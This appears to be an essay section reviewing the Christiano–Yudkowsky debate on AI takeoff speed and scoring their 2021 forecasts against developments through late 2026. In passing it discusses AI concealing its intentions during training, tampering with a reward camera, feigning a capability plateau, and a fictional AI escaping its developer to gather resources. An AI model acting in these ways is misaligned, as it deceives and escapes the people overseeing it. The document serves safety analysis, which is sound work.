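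AI's help with alignment research wouldn't be enough by itself. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away at the human pace of research, and alignment needs fifteen years of work. If AI doubles the pace of both, the danger arrives in five years, when alignment has had ten years' worth of work and is still five years' worth short. To finish in time, AI would have to triple the pace of alignment research while only doubling the rest, or people would have to use the help and then wait. Work that AI can't speed up, such as negotiating a treaty, would get only five years instead of ten. Christiano conceded that AI's help doesn't make the problem go away, but he claimed that researchers could get some use out of AI before self-improvement made it lethal.

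Christiano also had a new answer to the argument that an AI might hide its abilities until it was ready to act. Developers constantly train AIs to do things that look impressive, and training adjusts a network towards whatever scores well, so it should weed out any AI that holds back. He concluded that people will see an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can develop nanotechnology. This is a good argument about abilities that developers test, but it doesn't extend to intentions, which an AI could conceal while showing everything it can do. Christiano himself says in agreement 15 that a capable AI with almost any motivation might score well in training, because doing so preserves its influence.

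The longest-running misunderstanding was perhaps over the first critical try. Christiano accepted that people must succeed on that try but rejected the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments, and he accused Yudkowsky of switching between the two. This seems unfair to item 3, which explicitly allows for learning from weaker systems, but Yudkowsky's later items leave so little of that learning usable that the complaint is partly justified. Christiano expected plenty of feedback from toy models of alignment failures and from trying to understand what happens inside networks. He worried more that developers could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it. In his view, this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

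He didn't expect a drastic shift from safe training to dangerous use either, because developers would keep training AIs as the AIs gradually became more intelligent. He also pointed out that researchers can study deception in advance. They die if they fail to solve it, but otherwise they can go on to study the problems it was hiding. That answers Yudkowsky's point about the median fault, as long as people can tell whether they have solved deception or just taught the AI to deceive them better.

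On evolution the two men mostly restated their positions. Christiano still thought Yudkowsky's belief in sharp gains was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, and he found Yudkowsky's claims about hard thresholds even less plausible than those about speed. He suggested animal breeding as a different comparison. He thought people who bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely succeed, at least within the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until humans were far more capable than they are now. Breeding is closer to what AI developers do than natural selection is, but breeders can select only for the friendliness they can see.

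Christiano rejected the idea of a pivotal act. He argued that aligned AIs could lower the risk by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up what he called "free energy", the easy opportunities that a hostile AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. He thought that a laboratory powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order, and that governments would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He considered ordinary political influence unlikely to work, but gave it a much better chance than Yudkowsky gave humanity of surviving.

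### The sharp left turn

Two essays from mid-2022 give the fullest statement of MIRI's side of the question about weaker systems. Soares wrote one of them, *A central AI alignment problem*, with help from Bensinger. He predicted that AIs would at some point start to work very well in fields far beyond their training, including fields that let them reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees don't. He thought their alignment would then predictably fail to generalise with their capabilities.

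The reasoning is close to that of items 21 and 22 in *AGI Ruin*. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs because they make its predictions fail, but nothing comparable corrects a goal that merely coincides with the right one during training. For example, an AI might run a warehouse and get its score from a camera pointed at the shelves. If it misjudges demand, the shelves empty and its score drops. But an AI that wants full shelves and an AI that wants the camera to show full shelves get identical scores until one of them can tamper with the camera. More general ability makes the two behave differently, and by then it may be too late to choose between them.

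In the follow-up, Soares went through current research proposals to explain why he thought the field was neglecting this problem, though he considered some of them promising. He covered, for example, the work at Christiano's research centre on how to get an AI to report what it knows.

The AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* page defines the turn without specifying its speed, so the turn could take a day or three years. Four members of DeepMind's alignment team later separated the scenario into the claims that capabilities will generalise far, that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and that people won't be able to intervene. Takeoff speed bears most directly on the last claim. Christiano could accept that old techniques will fail and still hope people will have time to replace them.

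In *We may be able to see sharp left turns coming*, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda replied that an apparent jump may come from how performance is scored. On some language tests, models' accuracy leapt at a certain size, while the probability they gave to the correct answer had been rising smoothly. For example, if a model's probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 30% to 60%, and a single wrong answer has the rest, its accuracy on that question goes from 0% to 0% to 100%. Somebody watching the probabilities would have seen the change coming. This partly answers Gwern's objection that smooth scores don't show when a model will become useful, but only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

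Others examined whether alignment lags behind capabilities. Ramana Kumar, whose essay of 29 June 2022 appears in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022), collected arguments for and against, because he thought Soares and Yudkowsky had not spelled out theirs in much detail. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. Byrnes, who ended up mostly pessimistic, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. If people check each step of an AI's learning, they can correct its aims as well as its mistakes, but if it learns mostly by itself, experience will correct only its mistakes.

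### Cliffs and steep slopes

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought nearly all of these disputes came from different assumptions about continuity. *Continuity Assumptions* (Kulveit, 2022) distinguishes a true step, where a quantity jumps without passing through the values in between, from a slope so steep that it looks like a step from far away. People who expect true steps will sort AIs into weak and strong, general and narrow, honest and expertly deceptive, while people who expect slopes will expect AIs in between, such as one that has started to deceive people but is bad at it. Kulveit suspected that these intuitions come from a lifetime of doing mathematics and science, which would explain why single observations hardly change them. He saw very limited progress between Christiano's 2018 essay and the 2021 debate.

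With in-between systems, people would probably get more than one try, and they could align an AI about as capable as themselves and then try to carry its alignment over to its successors. Kulveit imagined developers who constantly test a model for deception while they train it. A single training step doesn't take it from hopeless at deception to deadly, so they catch it lying badly, learn from that, and slow down. By his count, an assumption of discontinuity is a strong component of 13 items in Yudkowsky's list, including the first critical try and the absence of weak pivotal acts. He added that continuity doesn't imply safety, because people might align every individual AI almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

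One commenter asked how continuity would help if a new algorithm reached the level of a preschool child in a day and superintelligence the day after. Kulveit answered that the developers could still stop at roughly human level, and might be watching for that point if an earlier, smaller disaster had frightened them. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have levelled off at human level until it was much stronger. The first commenter actually expected the progression to take a year or two, but thought people would waste that time because the problems wouldn't have easy solutions and competition would rule out a pause.

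The important factor seems to be how long the transition lasts compared with the time people need to respond. If a laboratory takes six weeks to spot a fault, understand it and fix it, a two-year transition allows about 17 rounds of correction and a one-day transition allows none, although both are continuous. Christiano's "years, perhaps months" may or may not leave enough time for correction, depending on how hard the faults are to fix.

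Another commenter defended Soares and Yudkowsky with an argument made on 14 September 2021, that the curves that turn out to be smooth may not be the ones that matter. Kulveit replied that he could just as well expect jumps in quantities nobody cares about.

In the most productive objection, a commenter accepted a slow takeoff and focused on two thresholds, the point at which AI becomes able to kill everyone and the point at which it becomes able to help people prevent that. The commenter read Yudkowsky as claiming that AI will reach the dangerous threshold first, which can be true even if progress is gradual. Today's AI may be only slightly better than yesterday's and still be the first for which killing everyone is a real option, so yesterday's behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do today.

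Kulveit wanted to drop pivotal acts from the discussion and aim for a path on which no single AI could ever kill everyone. The commenter answered that people would then need defences against nanotechnology, hacked nuclear systems, plagues, attacks on the power grid, ecological collapse, stolen military hardware and information warfare, each ready before a hostile AI could use the corresponding weapon. He thought people could probably survive the failure of any one defence except the one against nanotechnology. If each has an independent 90% chance of being ready, there is a 48% chance that all seven will be ready and about an 80% chance that enough will be ready for people to survive by his standard. But the failures probably wouldn't be independent. A government that neglects one defence is likely to neglect several, and the commenter expected laws and distrust of AI to hold back the defenders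 on all of them.

### Eight opinions from DeepMind

On 12 August 2022, Victoria Krakovna, who posts as Vika, published *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Eight people on the team had anonymously recorded whether they agreed with each item on Yudkowsky's list, speaking for themselves and not for DeepMind. Most of them thought it unlikely that the world would need a pivotal act, a single action by a small group that "flips the gameboard". They also disliked planning for one, partly for reasons given by the researcher Andrew Critch, who had warned that a laboratory with such plans would alarm everyone else.

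Readers can't use the published answers to test Kulveit's theory that one intuition about continuity underlies most of the disagreements. If the theory is right, a person who rejects the need for pivotal acts should tend to reject the other items that assume a jump. But the tables sort the answers to each item from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't follow any of the eight respondents from item to item. Vanessa Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) counts takeoff speed as only one of three sources of the dispute, along with attitudes to aligning AI built with existing methods and views on how to conduct the debate itself.

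### What to study while AI is still weak

In the comments on *AGI Ruin*, one person complained that people in AI safety had for years avoided thinking about pivotal acts. Another replied that many researchers expected a slower takeoff, in which the work a pivotal act would do is spread over many projects and several years. In that scenario, people would keep the aligned projects ahead of the others, catch failures early and spread good practice. He added that Christiano's estimate of roughly 30% for a fast takeoff, as defined by the doubling test, shouldn't be mistaken for the chance of a jump large enough to make a pivotal act possible.

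Leo Gao's *takes on takeoff* lists the effects a sudden jump in AI capability would have on alignment research. Techniques developed on weaker systems might stop working after the jump. Before it, researchers would find it harder to learn anything that would still apply afterwards, and their successes might give them a false sense of security. There would be less time, or none, between a warning and catastrophe. Methods in which one AI supervises a slightly smarter one would also fail if the next AI were much smarter.

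This gives someone who expects a jump reason to prefer theory to experiments on current models. Yudkowsky doubted the value of even fully understanding how a medium-strength AI thinks. He argued that learning it was planning to kill everyone wouldn't show anybody how to build a strong AI that wasn't, and another laboratory would go ahead two years later. Christiano thought the same discovery could convince other people of the danger and give researchers something to experiment on. A commenter on Kosoy's review described an intermediate case, in which AI improves gradually and predictably until it can do research by itself, then jumps to superintelligence. Experience with weaker systems would be useful up to that point, but any plan to have AIs help with alignment would depend on being able to stop before the jump.

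The consequences for policy work are less clear. The Berkeley competition entry, *MIRI Conversations*, concluded that a fast takeoff favours technical research, since the danger won't look more obvious later, and that a slow one favours building up governance and institutions. An earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum had concluded nearly the opposite, on the grounds that a slow takeoff might change the world so much that present policy work became irrelevant. Both conclusions can be right if they apply to different kinds of policy work. A regulator with competent staff could still be useful after several years of such change, but a detailed rule about the models of 2022 probably wouldn't be.

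Both men also had reason to want experiments that deliberately bring out later problems, such as deception, in weaker systems. Researchers who create a problem in the laboratory don't have to wait for it to arise naturally, so they can start on it even if takeoff turns out to be fast. In item 13, Yudkowsky allowed that researchers could do this, but he thought it sounded "kinda hard", because they would have to foresee all the really dangerous problems, produce them in the right form, and find solutions that still held in far more capable AIs. Christiano was more hopeful about all of this.

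## How the forecasts of 2021 fared by the end of 2026

Christiano made far more numerical forecasts than Yudkowsky did. When Yudkowsky asked for one, Christiano usually made it up on the spot and warned that anyone who looked into the subject could do better. Yudkowsky preferred to say which outcomes his view allowed. Because Yudkowsky often gave no competing number, a wrong forecast by Christiano does not automatically count as a success for him.

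### Coding tools and chips

On the first evening, Christiano guessed that revenue from coding tools like Codex would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Five years of doubling from $10 million would give $320 million. GitHub Copilot, the first big product built on Codex, went on sale in June 2022. Two years later Microsoft said Copilot was a larger business than GitHub had been when Microsoft bought it in 2018. Press reports had put GitHub's revenue at the time of the purchase at $200 to $300 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its coding tool, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year. Revenue from that product alone is about eight doublings from $10 million, or one about every seven months since the forecast.

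Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He suggested a bet that Christiano would win if revenue followed a smooth exponential and lose if it was jumpier, but they never settled how to measure the difference. The actual revenue does little to show which view was right. Yudkowsky's wide range gave more probability to revenue this high, but its growth looks more like what Christiano expected, because weak tools found paying customers years before strong ones did.

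Christiano did worse on Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI. He thought that it was charging about ten times what its chips cost to make, that rivals such as Google would erode this markup, and that its shares would lag those of other companies exposed to AI. He suggested the chipmaker TSMC as the comparison. He had lost the same bet the year before, and said that this made him like it more.

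He was right for the next twelve months, when both companies' shares fell and Nvidia's fell further, but very wrong after that. By the end of 2025 Nvidia's shares stood at about eight times their September 2021 price and TSMC's at about two and a half times. Nvidia reported revenue of $27 billion in the year to January 2022 and $216 billion in the year to January 2026. Its gross margin rose from 65% to 71%, which means its prices rose from about 2.9 times production cost to about 3.5 times. Google did become a serious competitor, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips, but demand grew so fast that Nvidia hardly needed to cut prices.

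Yudkowsky made no competing prediction about Nvidia. He said a wise reader should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, and by that standard Christiano lost to the market, not to Yudkowsky. Carl Shulman's forecast was better. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, he predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates and that buyers would get more value from them than they paid. He noted that investors already valued Nvidia at more than twice as much as Intel, which only made sense if they expected more "crazy growth". By late 2025 the ratio was about 25. Shulman was right about the growth, and his forecast did not depend on Nvidia staying ahead, because he allowed that another producer might overtake it.

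Yudkowsky called the growth in chip use relatively plausible on his own view. He thought it was arguably happening already, and he could imagine people using vast numbers of chips for things like artificial companions while the rest of the economy stayed the same. Chip sales alone are therefore weak evidence about takeoff. How buyers used the chips is better evidence. Most of the chips went to large technology companies for their own products and cloud services, as Shulman had expected.

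### The investment boom

Christiano said on 14 September that by things getting crazy he meant Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, a huge expansion of chipmaking that bid up the price of its inputs, and speculative share prices that helped to pay for it all. He thought investment and revenue would both probably reach the trillions. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

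Much of it has happened. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $25 billion on buildings and equipment in 2021 and $91 billion in 2025, and in February 2026 it forecast $175 to $185 billion for the year. Amazon planned about $200 billion and Meta $115 to $135 billion. Together the three planned to spend around $500 billion that year, mostly on data centres and chips for AI. Memory chips became scarce and expensive as a result. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

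This is the best result for Christiano among the economic forecasts, and it partly separates the views. But most of the money pays for computers that serve customers, so it isn't spending on automated AI research in the sense he described. Revenue also remains well short of trillions of dollars. By Todd's count, the combined yearly rate at OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in July 2026.

Yudkowsky had said that an observer should start to lean weakly towards Christiano if a single AGI project cost more than $50 billion, and that a cost of $10 trillion might justify odds of 20 to one in Christiano's favour. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-centre project on which they planned to spend $500 billion over four years. That sum is a little under halfway between Yudkowsky's two figures on a logarithmic scale, and interpolating between them gives odds of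 nearly four to one for Christiano. This overstates the evidence for him, because the money is planned rather than spent, and Stargate's computers will train many models and serve the public as well. Christiano had suggested in the chats that training one model might cost $100 billion, and nobody is known to have spent close to that.

In early 2023 Christiano proposed a more systematic way to score the two views. He wrote that on his view, general AI systems should earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. For the fast view, he supposed that takeoff might come at any annual revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion, and he spread the probability evenly over those six factors of ten. Once revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, a third of that probability is gone, and the evidence favours a slow takeoff by 1.5 to one. At $100 billion, two-thirds is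 gone and the ratio is three to one.

By that method, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic now favours Christiano's view by three to one. He complained that people who expected a fast takeoff, especially Yudkowsky, were not treating such growth as evidence against their view.

Steven Byrnes, who expects a fast takeoff, objected that Christiano had invented a prediction for his opponents. He wrote that the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict the half-life of tritium, and that nobody should say it therefore predicts every half-life from a femtosecond to the age of the universe equally. Likewise, he couldn't infer from his belief in a sudden takeoff how much money weaker AI would make, so he would estimate that from the size of the markets instead. Translation alone was worth about $60 billion a year, so he thought everybody should have expected non-AGI software to earn at least $1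 billion.

Christiano replied that a claim about takeoff speed is already a claim that weaker AI will not transform the world first. If Byrnes put a ceiling on what weaker AI could earn, he should say where it was and why it was not ten times higher. This seems right, but it also shows how much the ratio depends on how likely each level of earnings is under the fast view. Somebody who had always expected ordinary AI to earn as much as the internet does would have no reason to change their mind if it earned $100 billion, but would have to if it earned $10 trillion. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, judged that massive investment favoured the slower view by about two to one, which he called a modest update. That is probably more accurate than three to one, since Yudkowsky had at least allowed for profitable AI in lightly regulated fields.

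### World output

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that the world economy had grown by 3.3% in 2025, and forecast the same for 2026. Output rose by about 14% in the four years from 2021 to 2025, far short of doubling. Christiano thought a year of 10% growth was very likely before any catastrophe, but growth has not yet come close to that rate.

When Christiano described the spending boom, Yudkowsky answered that it might well add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output, but that he expected bureaucracy to stop it from adding much more. That is almost exactly what has happened so far. The three companies' $500 billion is about 0.4% of a world economy of some $117 trillion. The effect is larger in the United States, where most of the data centres are. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers and software made up about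 4% of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. He added that without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would probably have produced some growth in other parts of the economy.

Yudkowsky gets only a little credit for this, because he and Christiano both expected ordinary growth figures in the years before a boom. Flat output by 2026 would count against Christiano only if the dangerous part of takeoff were already close.

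Many forecasters now think it is. On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano's prediction would change if all hell broke loose in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that if this meant a Dyson sphere (a structure around the sun that captures its energy), he would have been wrong, because some of the assumptions behind his forecast would have failed. In 2022 he gave about a 15% chance of a singularity by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a singularity sooner, told him that if he assumed a 50% chance by 2030, he should also expect a faster takeoff and less competent governments.

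The arithmetic supports Kokotajlo. An economy that starts a four-year doubling at the end of 2026 must grow 19% a year from the start and won't finish doubling until the end of 2030. If AI can double the economy in a single year before then, the takeoff will count as fast by Christiano's own test, even though investors and the public have seen it coming for years.

### Smaller forecasts

Several other exchanges in the chats produced something that can now be checked.

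| Subject | What they said in 2021 | What happened | Does it separate the views? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Christiano's median for 2024 was quality like that of an able bilingual person typing fast, at about a cent a word | OpenAI demonstrated live spoken translation in May 2024, and text cost far less than a cent a word | Hardly; both thought good translation was within reach |
| Self-driving | Christiano gave Tesla a one in three chance of full self-driving in 2024 | Tesla's system still needed a driver to watch the road | No; Yudkowsky gave no figure |
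| Artificial companions | Yudkowsky imagined a $100 billion industry and a moral panic by about 2031 | Lawsuits and a federal inquiry by 2025, but little revenue | No |
| Everyday use | Yudkowsky thought neural networks might be as common by 2035 as computers were in 1995 or 2005 | ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 | Slightly, for Christiano |
| Pay | Cotra asked whether good AI researchers would earn $20 million a year | Meta reportedly offered one 24-year-old $250 million over four years | Slightly, for Christiano |

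In his answer about cars, Christiano gave Tesla a two-thirds chance of failing. If it did, he gave Waymo, Google's sister company, a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities. His forecast therefore implied a 60% chance (two-thirds times 90%) of the actual outcome, in which Tesla failed and Waymo operated in only a few cities. The forecast was sound, but it tested his knowledge of cars more than his view of takeoff.

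His forecast for translation was too cautious about price. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it charged $5 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, or less than three thousandths of a cent per word. He was also wrong to expect Google to have a reasonably large lead. But he was right that the method would be boring, as general language models translated well, much as he had described. Video calls got built-in speech translation only in 2025, roughly as he expected.

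Yudkowsky's forecast about everyday use matters because he offered it as a reason to doubt Christiano's story. In that story, AI had to be everywhere before it became dangerous, and Yudkowsky could just about imagine that happening by 2035. AI reached about a billion users, roughly as many as the internet had in 2005, about a decade before that date.

Both men thought AI would fail the Turing test until very late, and that forecast is harder to score. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, at the University of California San Diego, had people chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then say which was which. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. But a five-minute test with ordinary volunteers is much easier than one with the clever, practised judges Christiano had in mind. Both men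 will have been wrong if an AI passes the harder version while the economy is still growing normally.

### AI that does AI research

The things Christiano had ruled out before the four-year doubling included automated researchers that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input. He allowed that such things might arrive at the start of the four years.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, let an AI agent work unattended for about two days on the program he used to train a small language model. It tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy had chosen the goal and the score, but the agent devised and ran the experiments. This is at least very close to what Christiano had ruled out, and unless the economy takes off almost immediately, it will probably be his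 clearest miss. It was more likely on Yudkowsky's view, because he expected AI to do remarkable things while having little effect on the economy.

Companies have reported much larger effects on their own work. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. But writing code is only part of research. If it once took 30% of a researcher's time and is now 45 times as fast, research as a whole is only about 1.4 times as fast. Engineers also write more code when it takes less effort, and some of the extra code matters less.

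In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Christiano had expected AI's contribution to double about once a year around the crossover point. If AI's share of the work equaled its share of the progress, the ratio of AI's contribution to people's would have risen from about 0.01 to 0.35 in six months. That is about five doublings, where he had expected half of one. At that rate, the crossover would have been less than two months away.

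This calculation may well overstate the rise. Claude counts as leading a task only above some threshold of independence, so a modest improvement can move many tasks past it at once. In February, Claude was also helping with a great deal of work that people led. And Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, which may have inflated the ratings. But even if the true rise was several times slower, it was probably faster than one doubling a year. That suggests a steeper takeoff than Christiano expected, though still one with the gradual automation that he predicted and Yudkowsky didn't. Yudkowsky had said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world.

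Outside measurements are older and less dramatic. In 2025 the research group METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less. Both ranges of uncertainty included no effect.

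METR thought the true speed-up was probably higher, because many programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted AI's help with. The method that produced the clearest result in 2025 had almost stopped working a year later. The first study is still a reason for caution about surveys in which people estimate their own speed-up.

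METR also measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete half the time. This length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and about every four months from 2024. The tasks are mostly in software and have clear scores, so they are tidier than real research, where it can take months to learn whether an idea was good.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The project's forecasters all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development a great deal. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at practically every task before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They relied mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. This is the right thing to measure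 for Christiano's purposes, but one company's recent speedup is weak evidence for a date, and it may come from the kinds of work that are easiest to automate.

If they are right, takeoff will have had a long early period and a very short final one. Christiano thought it more likely than Yudkowsky did that there would first be several years of useful, profitable and increasingly independent AI. Yudkowsky put more probability on the final period happening while world output was still following its earlier trend.

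### Has the rise been smooth?

Yudkowsky had asked what anyone would put on the y-axis of a graph of AI progress. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one of the better answers so far. It combines many benchmarks by giving each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, then finding the values that best explain all the scores. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

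In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about eight points a year until the spring of 2024 and about 15 afterwards. In a September 2026 update, it put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best. That gain equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year, whereas AI Impacts had counted a jump as substantial only if it equalled ten years of progress.

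On this evidence, progress has been continuous, with one clear bend where the slope doubled. The bend came at about the time companies learned to train models to reason, before AI was doing much research by itself, so Christiano's feedback loop doesn't explain it. Shulman had told Yudkowsky that he would accept Yudkowsky's view if the graphs for automated programming showed a huge kink caused by one discovery much more important than the transformer. Yudkowsky agreed that such a kink was more likely on his own view than on Christiano's. The doubling is a milder version of that kink, so it is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

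A steady rise in capability can feel fast, as programming scores show. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs. In October 2023 the best model solved about 2% of the problems. On a version that people had checked for fairness, the best model solved 49% a year later and 81% in November 2025. Under the formula, if a is 0.2, a 14-point rise over a year can take a model from 20% to 80% on a benchmark of medium difficulty.

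The index is also biased towards smoothness because, like world output, it combines many separate things. A sudden gain in one important ability, such as running a long research project, might move the index by only a few points. Companies also test models internally before releasing them, so a graph of released models can smooth out a jump or create one.

### What the participants have said since

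In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the GPT design to level off not far beyond GPT-3. He conceded in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. This made him more worried, and he didn't withdraw his expectation of an abrupt end.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the danger in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, which MIRI announced as an attempt to raise the alarm about superintelligence. The book says much less about takeoff speed than the 2021 conversations did. It treats the outcome of building superintelligence as easy to predict and its timing as hard. It also returns to nuclear reactors to explain how a process that feeds on itself can leave operators only a narrow margin for error.

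The main story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is slower than Yudkowsky's scenario of everyone dropping dead in three seconds. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer and spends a long time gathering money, computers and human helpers. It puts off building a smarter successor because it doesn't yet know how to make one that would share its goals. The book presents this as only one way things could go, but the story leaves room for something like a gradual takeoff.

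Clara Collier, the editor of *Asterisk*, complained in her review that the book's argument that there is only one chance still depended on a sudden jump in AI ability, which the book hardly defended. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument didn't need a sudden jump, since some AI will be the first able to overpower people however gradually AI improves. The two were largely repeating the 2022 dispute over the first critical try.

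Byrnes remains closer to the old picture than almost anyone in the field. In 2023 he expected language models to level off at about the point where they could assist clever people but not replace them, because they couldn't keep inventing new concepts and building on them without going wrong. He thought a different kind of AI could do this, and that it might reach radical superintelligence within a couple of years of people widely understanding how to build it. In 2025 he wrote that most safety researchers considered such a scenario between extremely unlikely and already refuted, but that he still believed it. The proofs of 2026 and Anthropic's figures are evidence against the plateau he predicted, though people still supervise most of the research.

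Greenblatt, who disagrees with Byrnes, gave only about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 leading AI chips would go from an unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. But he gave about a 10% chance that, before AI had fully automated AI research, a sudden advance would equal at least two years of ordinary progress, and he thought people in AI safety underrated that possibility.

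Christiano said in early 2023 that he now saw a 50% chance, up from 25%, that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. That October, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he repeated his earlier estimates of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, this time for AI capable of building a Dyson sphere. He became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and has said less in public about takeoff since.

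Shulman had spoken to Patel a few months before Christiano did, and held the same position as in 2021. He described human-level AI as "deep, deep into an intelligence explosion", since weaker systems would already have sped up the research that produced it. He expected software to improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of new discoveries, a condition later researchers expressed as r above 1. His forecasts have probably needed less revision than those of the other main participants.

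Cotra has mostly had to revise her forecasts towards faster progress. In January 2026 she predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time, by METR's measure, on software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. By late February METR had measured a model that could do tasks roughly half that long at the same success rate. In March she published a correction, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.
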